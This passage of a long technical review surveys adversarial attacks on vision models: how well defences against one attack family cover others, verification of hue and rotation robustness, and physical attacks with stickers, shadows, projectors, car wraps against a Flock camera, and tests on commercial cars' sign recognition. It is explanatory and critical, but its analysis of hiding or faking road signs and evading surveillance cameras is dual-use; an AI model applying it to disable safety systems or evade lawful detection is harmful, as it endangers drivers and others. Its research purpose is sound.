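The effect is small but convincing, because it also appeared in the two other experiments, with different controls. It does not mean that people mistook the omelette for a cat. In a separate test, people made relatively few mistakes naming single perturbed pictures, even at 16/255.

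The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs may partly explain this, if people are slightly sensitive to some of them too. In another experiment at 16/255, people preferred a transformer's perturbations to a convolutional network's at a rate 10 to 13 percentage points above chance. The transformer's perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to prefer pictures whose perturbations had stronger edges.

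### Single pixels, patches and 3D objects

None of these experiments tested a one-pixel attack, although Fazlija and colleagues told their participants to treat dead pixels as a sign of editing. Su and colleagues' one-pixel attack usually changed the pixel's colour a lot, so the pixel could stand out against a plain background, but in a large photograph it might pass for a camera fault.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can guess the machine's wrong label. They used Karmon and colleagues' corner patches and renders of 3D objects with adversarial textures. For each picture, people chose between the machine's label and a random one. 87% of people did better than chance with the patches, and 83% did with the 3D objects. Some patches look a bit like their target, as Brown and colleagues' sticker looks like a toaster.

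*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* disputes how much people and machines agree. It reports that agreement fell to near chance after controlling for the choice of pictures and answers, and that people may have relied on simple clues such as colour. Guessing a label after being told that a machine got the picture wrong is also different from noticing a patch unprompted.

These experiments also leave out changes of pose, camera position and lighting. A photograph of a bus on its roof is genuine, so asking people whether it looks edited would not be a useful test. It would be better to ask them to name the object from the same view that fooled the model, especially for the more extreme of Alcorn and colleagues' random poses.

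## Does a defence against one family protect against the others?

A defence against one family usually protects only partly against the others, and sometimes not at all. Adversarial training and certified defences both start from a set of permitted changes that the developer chooses, and neither guarantees anything about images outside that set. A proof that covers changes of up to 8/255 per colour value doesn't cover one black pixel turned white. Randomised ablation has trouble with faint noise instead, because it relies on most of its random selections missing the altered pixels, and faint noise alters every pixel. PatchCleanser's proof also fails if the attacker changes anything outside the patch.

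Some protection can still carry over without a proof. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on one attack at a time and tested each network on four: L∞ noise of 8/255, L2 noise of size 1, the pixel-bending attack stAdv and the recolouring attack ReColorAdv. The table gives accuracy:

| Trained on | No attack | L∞ | L2 | Bending | Recolouring | Worst of the four |
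|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| L∞ noise | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| L2 noise | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% |
| Bending | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% | 5.1% | 0.0% |
| Recolouring | 93.4% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 65.0% | 0.0% |

Training on noise helped a lot against recolouring, but training on recolouring did little against noise. The protection against recolouring probably depends on ReColorAdv's limit on how much a colour can change. Natural Color Fool has no such limit, and in Fazlija and colleagues' test it fooled a noise-trained ImageNet model on 92.2% of photographs.

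### Average accuracy hides the worst case

The last column of the table gives union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack. This is the relevant figure when the attacker can choose the best attack for each image. The network trained on L∞ noise averages about 32% accuracy over the four attacks, but its union accuracy is 1.0%.

Newer models have the same problem. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten defended models from RobustBench against attacks in several norms. Their average accuracy over the norms was 12.3 percentage points lower than their accuracy under L∞ attacks alone, and their worst-case accuracy was 23.5 points lower. The models trained on L∞ noise were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

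### Can one classifier resist both?

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that for some data the answer is no. In their simplified model, every example has a class y, either +1 or −1, one strong feature and d weak ones:

**x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise**
**x₁, …, x_d ~ N(yη, 1), with η = α/√d**

N(yη, 1) is a bell curve with mean yη and standard deviation 1. Suppose p₀ is 95%, d is 10,000 and η is 0.03. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the class, because its mean of ±0.03 is small compared with its standard deviation. But the sum of all 10,000 features has a mean of ±300 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

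An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by that amount, which moves the mean of their sum from +300 to −300 but barely changes the strong feature. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can move the sum by only 2. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists the L∞ attack and fails under the L1 attack, while the reverse is true of one that uses the sum.

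A better classification rule can't avoid this. The L∞ attack leaves the strong feature of a class +1 example pointing to +1 but makes its weak features look like class −1. Flipping the strong feature of a class −1 example with the L1 attack produces the same combination. The two cases are statistically identical but have opposite correct labels, so no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy over the two attacks, which is what it would get by always answering +1.

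Rotation conflicts with L∞ noise in a similar way. Tramèr and Boneh arranged the features in a grid, so that rotating or shifting the image moves the strong feature to one of several places (49 for shifts of up to three pixels each way). A classifier can ignore those places, but then it depends on the weak features and fails under noise. For this pair of attacks, the best possible average accuracy approaches 50% as the number of places grows.

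Photographs are much more complicated than the data the theorem assumes, and Tramèr and Boneh don't present it as proof that real models must fail. People can recognise a dog in a photograph that is slightly noisy or slightly rotated, so photographs must contain features that survive both changes.

### What joint training costs in robustness

To measure the conflict on real images, Tramèr and Boneh trained some networks on a single attack and others on several. The most successful joint method usually ran every attack on each training image and trained on whichever gave the highest loss. If there were no conflict and all the failures fell on the same images, a joint model could match the lowest accuracy that any single-attack model had against its own attack. The table calls this the ideal:

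| Images and attacks | Ideal | Joint model, worst attack | Joint model, blended attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotation | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| Handwritten digits, L∞ and rotation | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| Handwritten digits, L∞, L1 and L2 | 71.8% | 52.4% | – |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is about five points, with a fairly small L∞ budget of 4/255. The much larger loss in the last row comes partly from gradient masking. The network learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold, which removes faint noise from a digit's black background. This also makes the gradient zero below the threshold, so the gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks used in training missed larger changes that would have crossed it, while gradient-free attacks found them.

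In the last column, the attacker splits the budget between two kinds of change, such as half the noise and half the rotation. For a linear classifier, blending two kinds of noise gains nothing, because the effect is a weighted average of their separate effects. This argument doesn't apply to rotation, which moves pixel values instead of adding to them, and blending noise with rotation did far more damage. *Efficient Search of Comprehensively Robust Neural Architectures via Multi-fidelity Evaluation* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a longer attack that changes hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation in turn, and can also search for the most damaging order.

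Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, studied 21 attacks, including artificial fog, snow and blur. They took a CIFAR-10 model that already resisted L∞ noise, trained it further on one attack at a time, and measured how its accuracy under the others changed. Training on noise improved accuracy under most of the semantic attacks, but training on most semantic attacks reduced accuracy under noise. Overall, the changes added up to a loss of accuracy. *TaFD* (2026) attributes the conflict to noise mostly affecting fine texture while semantic attacks affect the picture on a larger scale.

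Wang and colleagues' method trains on one attack per step to save time. It keeps a running estimate of how much training on each attack has recently helped or harmed robustness to the others, then picks the more helpful attacks more often and the rest occasionally.

The highest recent union accuracies are only small improvements on earlier results, and they cover only norm-bounded attacks, leaving out patches, rotations and 3D changes. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several expert networks and chooses how to use them for each image. Its union accuracy over L1, L2 and L∞ attacks is 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The better of two earlier methods got 15.86% and 37.52%. *S2O* (2026) reports a record on CIFAR-10 for the same three norms, with budgets that include an L1 size of 12, enough to turn four black pixels white.

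### Attacks the developer didn't expect

A developer can't train on an attack that nobody has invented yet. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, simulated this by keeping some attacks out of training. They trained 48 models, each on one of eight attacks, and scored robustness to an attack A like this:

**UAR(A) = 100 × (model's accuracy, summed over six attack strengths) / (accuracy of models trained on A, summed over the same strengths)**

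A score of 100 on an attack means the model does as well as models trained specifically on that attack. The overall score is the average across six attacks: L1 noise, bending, changes to JPEG compression data, fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture). On ImageNet-100, an ordinary model scored 14.0.

Training on L∞ noise raised the overall score to 42.3 at a budget of 4/255. At 32/255 the overall score fell to 31.8, even though the score against L∞ noise rose from 72.1 to 88.1. A developer who tested only with L∞ noise would therefore have picked the model with the lower overall score. Among the single attacks, training on L2 noise gave the highest overall score, 50.7. Training on both L2 and L∞ noise raised this to 50.9 but took twice the computation.

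AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training image, raised a standard ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without adversarial training. It also raised accuracy on clean images from 94.2% to 95.1%. Its score is less than half that of L2 adversarial training, but it requires very little from the developer.

Every attack in this test had to make the model predict a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error, so the scores may overstate the models' robustness. *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2023) later added eighteen new attacks to the benchmark and found a range of training techniques that improve robustness to them.

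### Training on changes people can hardly see

Laidlaw and colleagues tried to cover many attacks with a single limit. Instead of a norm, they used the LPIPS distance:

**d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂**

Here φ(x) is the list of a neural network's internal values for image x, after rescaling. Their perceptual adversarial training (PAT) works like ordinary adversarial training, but the attack may make any change that keeps d below a limit ε. The attack maximises:

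**margin(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)**

The margin is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class. The second term is zero within the limit and grows outside it.

They chose LPIPS because it gives similar distances to attacks that people find similarly hard to see. An L∞ budget large enough to include slight bending would also allow very heavy noise. To check LPIPS against human judgement, they showed people two pictures for a second each and asked whether they were the same. The average LPIPS distance for each attack had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people saw a difference. Fazlija and colleagues found much lower correlations, but they compared individual pictures and included far more visible attacks, so the two results don't contradict each other.

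On CIFAR-10, PAT reached 27.8% union accuracy over the four attacks in the first table, without training on any of them. A model trained on all four reached 21.4% and took four times as long to train. On ImageNet-100, with JPEG changes as a fifth attack, PAT reached 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for the best model trained on a single attack.

This broader protection is also weaker. The CIFAR-10 model had 71.6% accuracy on clean images and 28.7% under L∞ noise, compared with 49.0% for the model trained on that noise. When Laidlaw and colleagues attacked the models directly within an LPIPS limit, accuracy fell to 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and to 2.4% for the best ImageNet-100 model. A visible patch can also exceed the LPIPS limit.

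### Proving that a range of hues or angles is safe

A proof of robustness would be more reliable than these attack results, but it isn't easy even for a change with one setting, such as hue or rotation angle, because the setting varies continuously. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, point out that a classifier could classify an image correctly at 30° and at 30.00009° and still fail somewhere in between.

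Existing verifiers handle ranges of pixel values by calculating upper and lower bounds on each layer's output. A naive approach is to find how much each pixel's value can change as the hue shifts, then run the verifier on every picture within those ranges. Those ranges include pictures in which one pixel turns green while its neighbour turns purple, which no single hue shift can produce. The verifier therefore has to prove far more than necessary, and usually fails.

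Semantify-NN, a tool by Mohapatra and colleagues, puts an extra layer in front of the classifier. The layer takes the hue shift as input and produces the recoloured picture, so all the pixels change together. This works well for hue because the conversion to red, green and blue consists of straight-line pieces, which simple network units can reproduce exactly. As the hue goes round the wheel, for example, red stays at its maximum up to 60°, falls steadily to its minimum at 120°, and stays there until 240°.

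For a small CIFAR-10 network, the naive method could guarantee an average hue shift of 0.4°. The extra layer raised this to about 24°, and checking the range in smaller pieces raised it to about 108°. A grid search found the first failures at about 118° on average, so the guarantee was close to the best possible. However, the tests used one random wrong class per image, and a guarantee against every wrong class would cover a smaller range.

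Rotation is much harder to verify. As the picture turns, each original pixel affects a given position only over a tiny range of angles, so pixel values rise and fall sharply. The verifier encloses these curves between straight lines, which fit badly unless the range of angles being checked is very narrow. Such a proof also covers every blend of the pictures it checks, and a blend of several rotated digits may look like a different digit.

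For the same network, the extra layer alone could guarantee robustness only up to 0.008° of rotation. The researchers estimated that useful results would take around 40,000 separate pieces. They made this practical by letting many pieces share most of the calculation, which raised the guarantee to 10.65°. The grid search found failures at 30.81° on average, and it is unknown whether the network is robust between those two angles. Whole-pixel shifts are easier to check because a computer can try them all, in under a second per image for this network.

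### Training on bad camera positions

*Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, the 2023 paper that criticised ViewFool's use of a single distribution of views, also applied adversarial training to camera viewpoints. For each object, the inner search learns several distributions of views that mislead the classifier, using a NeRF to render them. The outer step trains the classifier on images sampled from those distributions.

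The main obstacle is computation, because each search needs many renders and the bad views change as the classifier improves. The method reduces this work by letting objects share clouds of bad views, since a view that hides the identifying parts of one chair will often do the same for another. The developer also needs many photographs or a 3D model of each training object. The training adds new views but no noise or patches, so there is little reason to expect it to help against either.

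### When a model ignores too much

A defence can also make a model too insensitive. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied changes that alter the true class of a picture without changing the model's prediction. In one of their ImageNet examples, a change with an L2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, so a model that resisted every change of that size would still classify the picture as a goldfinch.

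The experiment used handwritten digits. For each digit, a program found the closest training image of another class, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it while staying within the perturbation budget. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them chose the same new digit. With an L∞ budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of digits and the researcher on 88%.

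One certified model was proven at least 87% accurate under any change within that budget. It kept the original label on 96% of the program's 100 pictures, but its labels matched people's on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the handmade pictures, its labels matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but it assumes the original label is still right even when the changed picture shows a different digit.

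Training with budgets below 0.1 also made models worse than an undefended one on these pictures, so the problem isn't limited to the 0.4 budget, which is about 13 times the usual 8/255. It isn't limited to digits either, although they are unusually easy to redraw. Bartoldson and colleagues found CIFAR-10 images that no longer matched their labels after perturbations of 8/255.

A better distance measure would reduce the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one is as hard to build as a perfect classifier. If a measure always put pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes, a program could classify any picture by finding its nearest labelled example. This limit applies to LPIPS as well as to norms.

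### Combining separate defences

A developer could combine several models, each trained to resist one type of attack, instead of training one model to resist them all. Tramèr and Boneh warn that two classifiers that each resist a different attack may resist neither attack once combined. For example, if the system averages their scores, noise can make one classifier so confident in a wrong answer that its score outweighs the other's.

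Choosing between the models can work better. A simple program could recognise rotated CIFAR-10 pictures by their black corners, send them to a rotation-trained model, and send all others to a noise-trained one. This would match the average of the two models' accuracies, each against the attack it was trained on, if the attacker used only one kind of change at a time. If the attacker rotated a picture and then added noise, the program would send it to the rotation-trained model, which had 0.0% accuracy under L∞ noise.

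The effect of joint training on clean accuracy depends heavily on the attack budgets. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 model for L∞ and L1 noise had 91.2% clean accuracy, compared with 95.7% for an ordinary model. Their joint model for L∞ noise and rotation had 93.1%, slightly more than the 92.0% of a model trained on L∞ noise alone, perhaps because the rotated images also served as useful extra training data. If training runs every attack on every image, the computation needed to generate attacks grows in proportion to their number, and adversarial training already takes a lot of computation with one attack.

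## Do the attacks work on cameras, roads and commercial products?

The attacks sometimes work in these settings, but much less often than on image files. Most attacks described so far feed the altered picture directly into the model. In a product, software may compress and resize the picture first. A physical attack also has to survive printing and changes in distance, angle and lighting. The camera then takes many pictures in a row, and the product uses its own rules to turn the model's outputs into an action.

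### Compression, resizing and printing

JPEG compression cuts a picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of that pattern's step size. In the standard table for medium quality, the brightness steps run from 10 for some coarse patterns to 121 for some of the finest. Random noise of ±8 on the 0–255 scale changes each strength by about 8. A change of that size often survives rounding in the coarse patterns, but rarely in the finest ones.

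Resizing averages neighbouring pixels. Suppose software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, so that each new pixel is the average of 16 old ones:

| Change to the original | What is left after shrinking |
|---|---|
| Every value shifted up or down at random by 8/255 | Shifts of typically 2/255 |
| One black pixel turned white | One pixel about 6% of the way from black to white |
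| A 40×40 patch made of large areas of colour | A 10×10 patch with mostly the same colours |
| The same hue shift for every pixel | Roughly the same hue shift |

Real attack noise isn't random, and smoother noise survives better. A photograph of an overturned bus loses nothing important in either step, because it is an ordinary photograph.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) ran the first well-known test with printed images in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They made small changes to every pixel of a set of pictures, printed them, photographed the prints with a phone and classified the photographs with Inception-v3. With the one-step attack FGSM and a budget of 16/255, the network misclassified about two thirds of the photographs. The attack did not cause all of these errors, because the network also misclassifies some photographs of unaltered pictures.

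Iterative attacks, which take many small steps, were stronger when the model received the image files, but they lost more of their effect when the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues thought these attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. They also altered the files themselves and found that changes in brightness and contrast had little effect on the attacks, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid most of the iterative ones in some settings.

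This physical test was easy because the camera photographed a flat print from close by, and software cropped the photo so that the picture filled the frame as it had in the original file.

### Does a moving camera defeat the attack?

In a car camera's image, a sign 75 centimetres wide might be 30 pixels wide at a distance of 30 metres and 180 pixels wide at 5 metres. A sticker a third as wide as the sign therefore has to work at both 10 and 60 pixels across.

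In July 2017, Jiajun Lu and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* that changes in distance and angle would protect cars. They photographed printed, perturbed stop signs under such changes, and the models they tried still recognised the sign in most of the pictures. About a week later, OpenAI replied with a printed picture of a kitten that a classifier labelled as a computer from many distances and angles. The attack averaged over viewing conditions, a method called expectation over transformation that later became standard for patches.

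The reply refuted the general claim that changes of view defeat an attack, but it used a classifier, and Lu and colleagues were mainly concerned with object detectors. A classifier usually gets a picture already cropped to the object, but a detector has to find the objects itself. It scores many candidate boxes and reports those whose score passes a threshold. To hide a stop sign, the attacker has to keep the score of every box that fits the sign reasonably well below that threshold, wherever the sign is in the frame.

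Later in 2017, Lu and colleagues tested the stickered stop signs that Eykholt and colleagues had used to fool sign classifiers, and found that two standard detectors still recognised them. Eykholt's group then optimised new stickers against a detector directly, and in 2018 reported hiding a stop sign from that detector in 63.5% of outdoor video frames.

### Patches on 14,651 real signs

Physical tests like these usually involve one or two signs, which is too few to measure a success rate well. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built a larger test, *REAP*, from 8,433 street photographs taken around the world, covering 14,651 signs. They worked out how a flat sticker would look on each sign, given the sign's angle and lighting.

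The angle comes from four reference points on the sign's outline, which fix a perspective transformation. For the lighting, every colour value P in the patch becomes:

**P′ = αP + β**

β is roughly how bright the darkest parts of the real sign look in the photograph, and α is the difference in brightness between its bright and dark parts. On a sign in shade, α might be 0.3 and β 0.2. Black in the patch then becomes 0.2 and white becomes 0.5, so the patch keeps 30% of its contrast. Hingun and colleagues compared the simulated patches with printed patches in 44 photographs of real signs. The simulated colours were off by about 0.11 on a scale of 0 to 1.

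They attacked three object detectors with white-box access, using a single patch for all signs of a kind. A success meant that the detector missed or mislabelled a sign it had found before. For comparison, they ran the same attacks on a simpler test in which clean drawings of signs sit on random backgrounds. The table gives success rates with signs grouped into 11 kinds by shape and size:

| Detector | 10×10-inch patch, drawn signs | 10×10-inch patch, real signs | Two 10×20-inch patches, drawn signs | Two 10×20-inch patches, real signs |
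|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |

The simple test on drawings of signs overstated the attack success rate for every detector and patch size. The kinds of sign that were easiest to attack in drawings were also often not the easiest in real photographs.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches are less of a threat than previously believed. That is fair for the small patch, but the two large ones still worked more than 80% of the time. On a stop sign 36 inches wide, they would cover about 37% of the surface, compared with 9% for the small patch, so a passer-by would almost certainly notice them. The paper's text also understates the small patch's effect in this version of the test. It reports a rise in missed signs of 8 to 12 percentage points, while the table shows rises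 of 23 to 32. In the main version, with 100 kinds of sign, the rise was 11 to 18 points for the small patch and 46 to 54 for the large ones.

Lighting mattered more than the exact angle. Removing the lighting adjustment raised the attack's success rate by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. A simulation that pastes a patch into a photograph at full contrast therefore overstates how well a printed copy would work.

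Adversarial training on patches greatly reduced the small patch's success rate, to 5.1% on Faster R-CNN, 12.7% on YOLOF and 0.1% on DINO. Large patches still succeeded 53.6% of the time on Faster R-CNN and 64.3% on YOLOF. The DINO result may be so low partly because the detector learned to treat these patches as a clue that a sign is present. After training, it missed 6.1% of signs without a patch but only 1.1% of those with a small one. Patches computed separately for each sign, which are a harder test, raised the success rate on DINO only to 2.7%. Hingun and colleagues still want more research before anyone relies on adversarial training.

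### Shadows, projectors and stickers on the lens

An attacker can also exploit lighting, which strongly affects what a camera sees. In *Shadows Can Be Dangerous* (2022), Yiqi Zhong and colleagues searched for the shape and position of a shadow on a road sign that would make a classifier misread it. Simulated shadows fooled two sign classifiers on 98.23% and 90.47% of test pictures, and real shadows worked more than 95% of the time with a moving camera. Shadows on signs are common, so people would have little reason to suspect one. But the classifiers were given pictures of the sign alone, so the success rates are little evidence of whether a detector would still find the sign.

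Giulio Lovisotto and colleagues (2020), in *SLAP*, projected a pattern onto a stop sign and tested it on both detectors and classifiers. An attacker can switch the projection on for one passing car and then off again. Because a projector can only add light, the pattern fades as daylight gets stronger.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that puts a see-through sticker with a pattern of dots on the camera lens, so that a classifier mislabels every object of one chosen class. The dots appear in the picture as blurred spots because the sticker is so close to the lens. The attacker needs access to the camera but doesn't have to touch the objects.

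### Four cars on a rooftop

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on finished products, which none of the tests above used. The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from popular brands, all 2023 or 2024 models, and drove them towards stickered signs in a rooftop car park. They reported each model's results anonymously. The cars show the driver the signs they recognise, and an attack counted as a success if the right sign was missing from the display when the driver needed it.

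The manufacturers don't publish their models, so these were transfer attacks. Wang and colleagues picked the three published attacks that had already hidden a physical sign from a model other than the one they were made for: RP2, by Eykholt and colleagues, and the later SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had public code, so the team rebuilt them with some help from the original researchers and used two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, to make each one.

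Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, with one car doing both. That makes five pairs of car and sign, and with three attacks and two surrogates, 30 combinations. Each got three runs:

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful runs on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 3 of 30 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 30 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 30 |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

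Without stickers, every car showed the right sign every time. With stickers, 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid the stop sign from the one car that recognises both stop and speed limit signs. Neither attack worked on that car with the other surrogate, and no attack hid a speed limit sign from it. FTE performed best of the three attacks in its original paper, where it also fooled one unnamed commercial vehicle, but it fooled none of the cars in this test.

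With only three runs per combination, the individual results are uncertain. Three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures with one as high as 63%. The overall result of 84 failures in 90 runs is much firmer. However, the 51.6% and 6.67% rates aren't directly comparable, because the original papers averaged over video frames from research models, while Wang and colleagues scored each approach to the sign as a whole.

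They estimate that their tests represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. The estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four brands. The results also may not apply to newer driving systems built on vision-language models.

### How the cars remember a sign

Part of the explanation may lie outside the detector. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one to three seconds, then removed the sign. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. The stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed the spot, and the speed limit appeared once the car had passed it. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections across video frames, typically drops an object within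 about three seconds of last detecting it.

These cars store the type of sign and where it was, and clear the record only after passing the place. One good look is therefore enough. Someone who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while someone who wants to create a false sign has to succeed only once. If each of m chances is independent and the attack works with probability p at each one, then:

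**hiding succeeds with probability pᵐ**
**a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ**

Suppose the car gets 20 independent chances. A sticker with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time must work all 20 times, which has probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A fake with a 10% chance of registering each time needs to work only once, which has probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The usual score, averaged over frames, would be nine times higher for the first attack.

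Wang and colleagues use fewer chances, from two to five. With five chances and a 50% success rate for each, hiding works 3% of the time and a false sign works 97% of the time. They also prove that hiding is never easier than creating a false sign if both attacks have the same success rate at each distance.

To see what memory would do to published attacks, they measured each attack's success on a research detector at different distances, with full access to that detector, and put the results into a version of the formula:

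| Attack | Average over frames | Weakest 5-metre stretch | Estimated success against a car with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% | 5.2% |

FTE hid the sign in 88.9% of frames from less than 5 metres away, but in only 3.1% between 15 and 20 metres, where a car would almost certainly have detected it. A car at road speed crosses 5 metres in less than half a second, which the formula often counts as only part of a chance to detect the sign, so the estimate can be slightly above 3.1%. Against six other detectors, the three attacks hid the sign in an average of 39.1% of frames, and the estimate with memory was 12.6%.

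The formula's result depends heavily on speed. Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour, the limit in the car park, and started about 50 metres from the sign. If a car needs one second to store a sign, it would have about 22 chances to do so during that approach, and a sticker that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance would hide it throughout only 10% of the time. At 30 miles per hour the car would have about four chances, and the same sticker would work 66% of the time. The rooftop test may therefore understate how often hiding would succeed on a road. But one second was the shortest display they tried, and a car that needs only a fifth of a second would get nearly 20 chances even at 30 miles per hour.

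Independence is also a strong assumption. Glare or a bad angle that spoils an attack at one moment will probably still spoil it a moment later. If the same number of failures are clustered in this way, more approaches will have none.

Memory can't fully explain the poor results. One car didn't remember stop signs, yet all six combinations tried on it failed. The only car that any attack fooled did remember them. The simpler explanation for many of the failures is that a pattern made for a public detector didn't transfer to the manufacturer's detector.

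Wang and colleagues tried only hiding attacks on these four cars, so the other half of the prediction, that false signs are easier, remains untested on them. Using the formula, they estimate that SIB's false signs would succeed 64.2% of the time on other detectors, compared with 12.4% for its hiding stickers. A 2020 experiment is consistent with the prediction. Ben Nassi and colleagues showed a plain picture of a stop sign, with no adversarial pattern, on a digital billboard for less than half a second, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped for it.

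### A patterned Toyota and a Flock camera

Flock Safety sells US police departments cameras that photograph passing vehicles and read their licence plates. The software also records features such as make, colour and body style. At the Def Con hacking conference in August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen had a 2009 Toyota Yaris driven past one of these cameras with a computer-generated pattern covering its bodywork but not its plate. According to *An "invisible" car?* (Cluley, 2026), the camera recorded the car but its detection software logged nothing.

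Swearingen's project, noRecognition, uses a model to generate patterns, test them on detection software and adjust the ones that fail. He says he has run about 31 million tests and beaten all 11 open-source detectors he tried. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* reports that these detectors include software used in systems associated with Flock. They still differ from the finished product, as the four cars on the rooftop showed.

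The 31 million tests reported in Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) were digital, which narrows the claim. Swearingen also says that a pattern that beats one model often won't beat several others, and that he is still looking for one that works on many at once. So he has found a pattern for each of the 11 detectors, which is a weaker result than a single pattern that fools all of them.

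Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) noted in August that the demonstration was a single test and that Donut Media, the car channel that took part, had not yet released its video. The footage, released later, showed a weaker effect. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera was over 90% confident that the unwrapped Yaris was a vehicle. Swearingen says the camera saves a picture only when its confidence is at least 75%. With the whole body wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which would make the car unsafe to drive on a road. The article doesn't say whether the footage shows the Def Con drive or a separate test.

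The footage doesn't include a control car wrapped in plain vinyl, windows included. Windows help make a car recognizable, so covering them might lower a detector's confidence whatever is printed on the cover, much as ordinary roof decals did in Shrestha and colleagues' simulations. Without this control, the footage doesn't show how much of any effect comes from the pattern rather than the covered windows.

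The reports also omit how many times the car drove past in each condition. This matters because a moving car, like a sign, is hard to hide if the pattern has to work in every frame, as it does when one frame above the threshold is enough to save a picture. Swearingen told TechCrunch that the wheels were a challenge, which makes sense because a wrap leaves them exposed.

None of these articles quotes a response from Flock or describes an independent test. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't train their software on them. That is a sensible precaution, but it makes an independent test difficult to arrange.

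Swearingen is also selling clothes with the patterns, and his crowdfunding campaign had raised more than $40,000 by the time Fast Company wrote about it. Adversarial patterns are harder to make work on clothing than on a car, because clothing folds. *Physical adversarial attacks vs the sim to real gap*, by a researcher at Two Six Technologies, describes two failed attempts to build wearable attacks, one with duct tape and one with cardboard squares. Both relied on a simulation that left out how materials wrap, bend and cast shadows on a body.

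A protester who wears a patterned hoodie to evade cameras could be harmed if it fails, and would have no way of knowing that a camera had recognised them. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) found that papers on physical attacks gave few details about the people the attacks were tested on, and that the testing was often an afterthought. Advocates had already approached several of its authors about using such techniques in high-risk situations. Swearingen says he began his project partly because he felt uneasy about cameras tracking him at a protest.

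## Are today's vision-language models fooled in the same ways?

Most of the attacks so far target models that pick from a fixed list of classes or draw boxes around objects. Many vision-language models answer in free text instead, so the attacker has no list of wrong classes to aim for, and researchers need another way to decide whether an attack worked.

### Moving the picture's internal representation

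CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two encoders. One turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the other does the same for a caption. Training on captioned pictures from the web brings the embeddings of matching pictures and captions close together. To classify a photograph, the user compares its embedding with those of "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and picks the caption whose embedding is closest.

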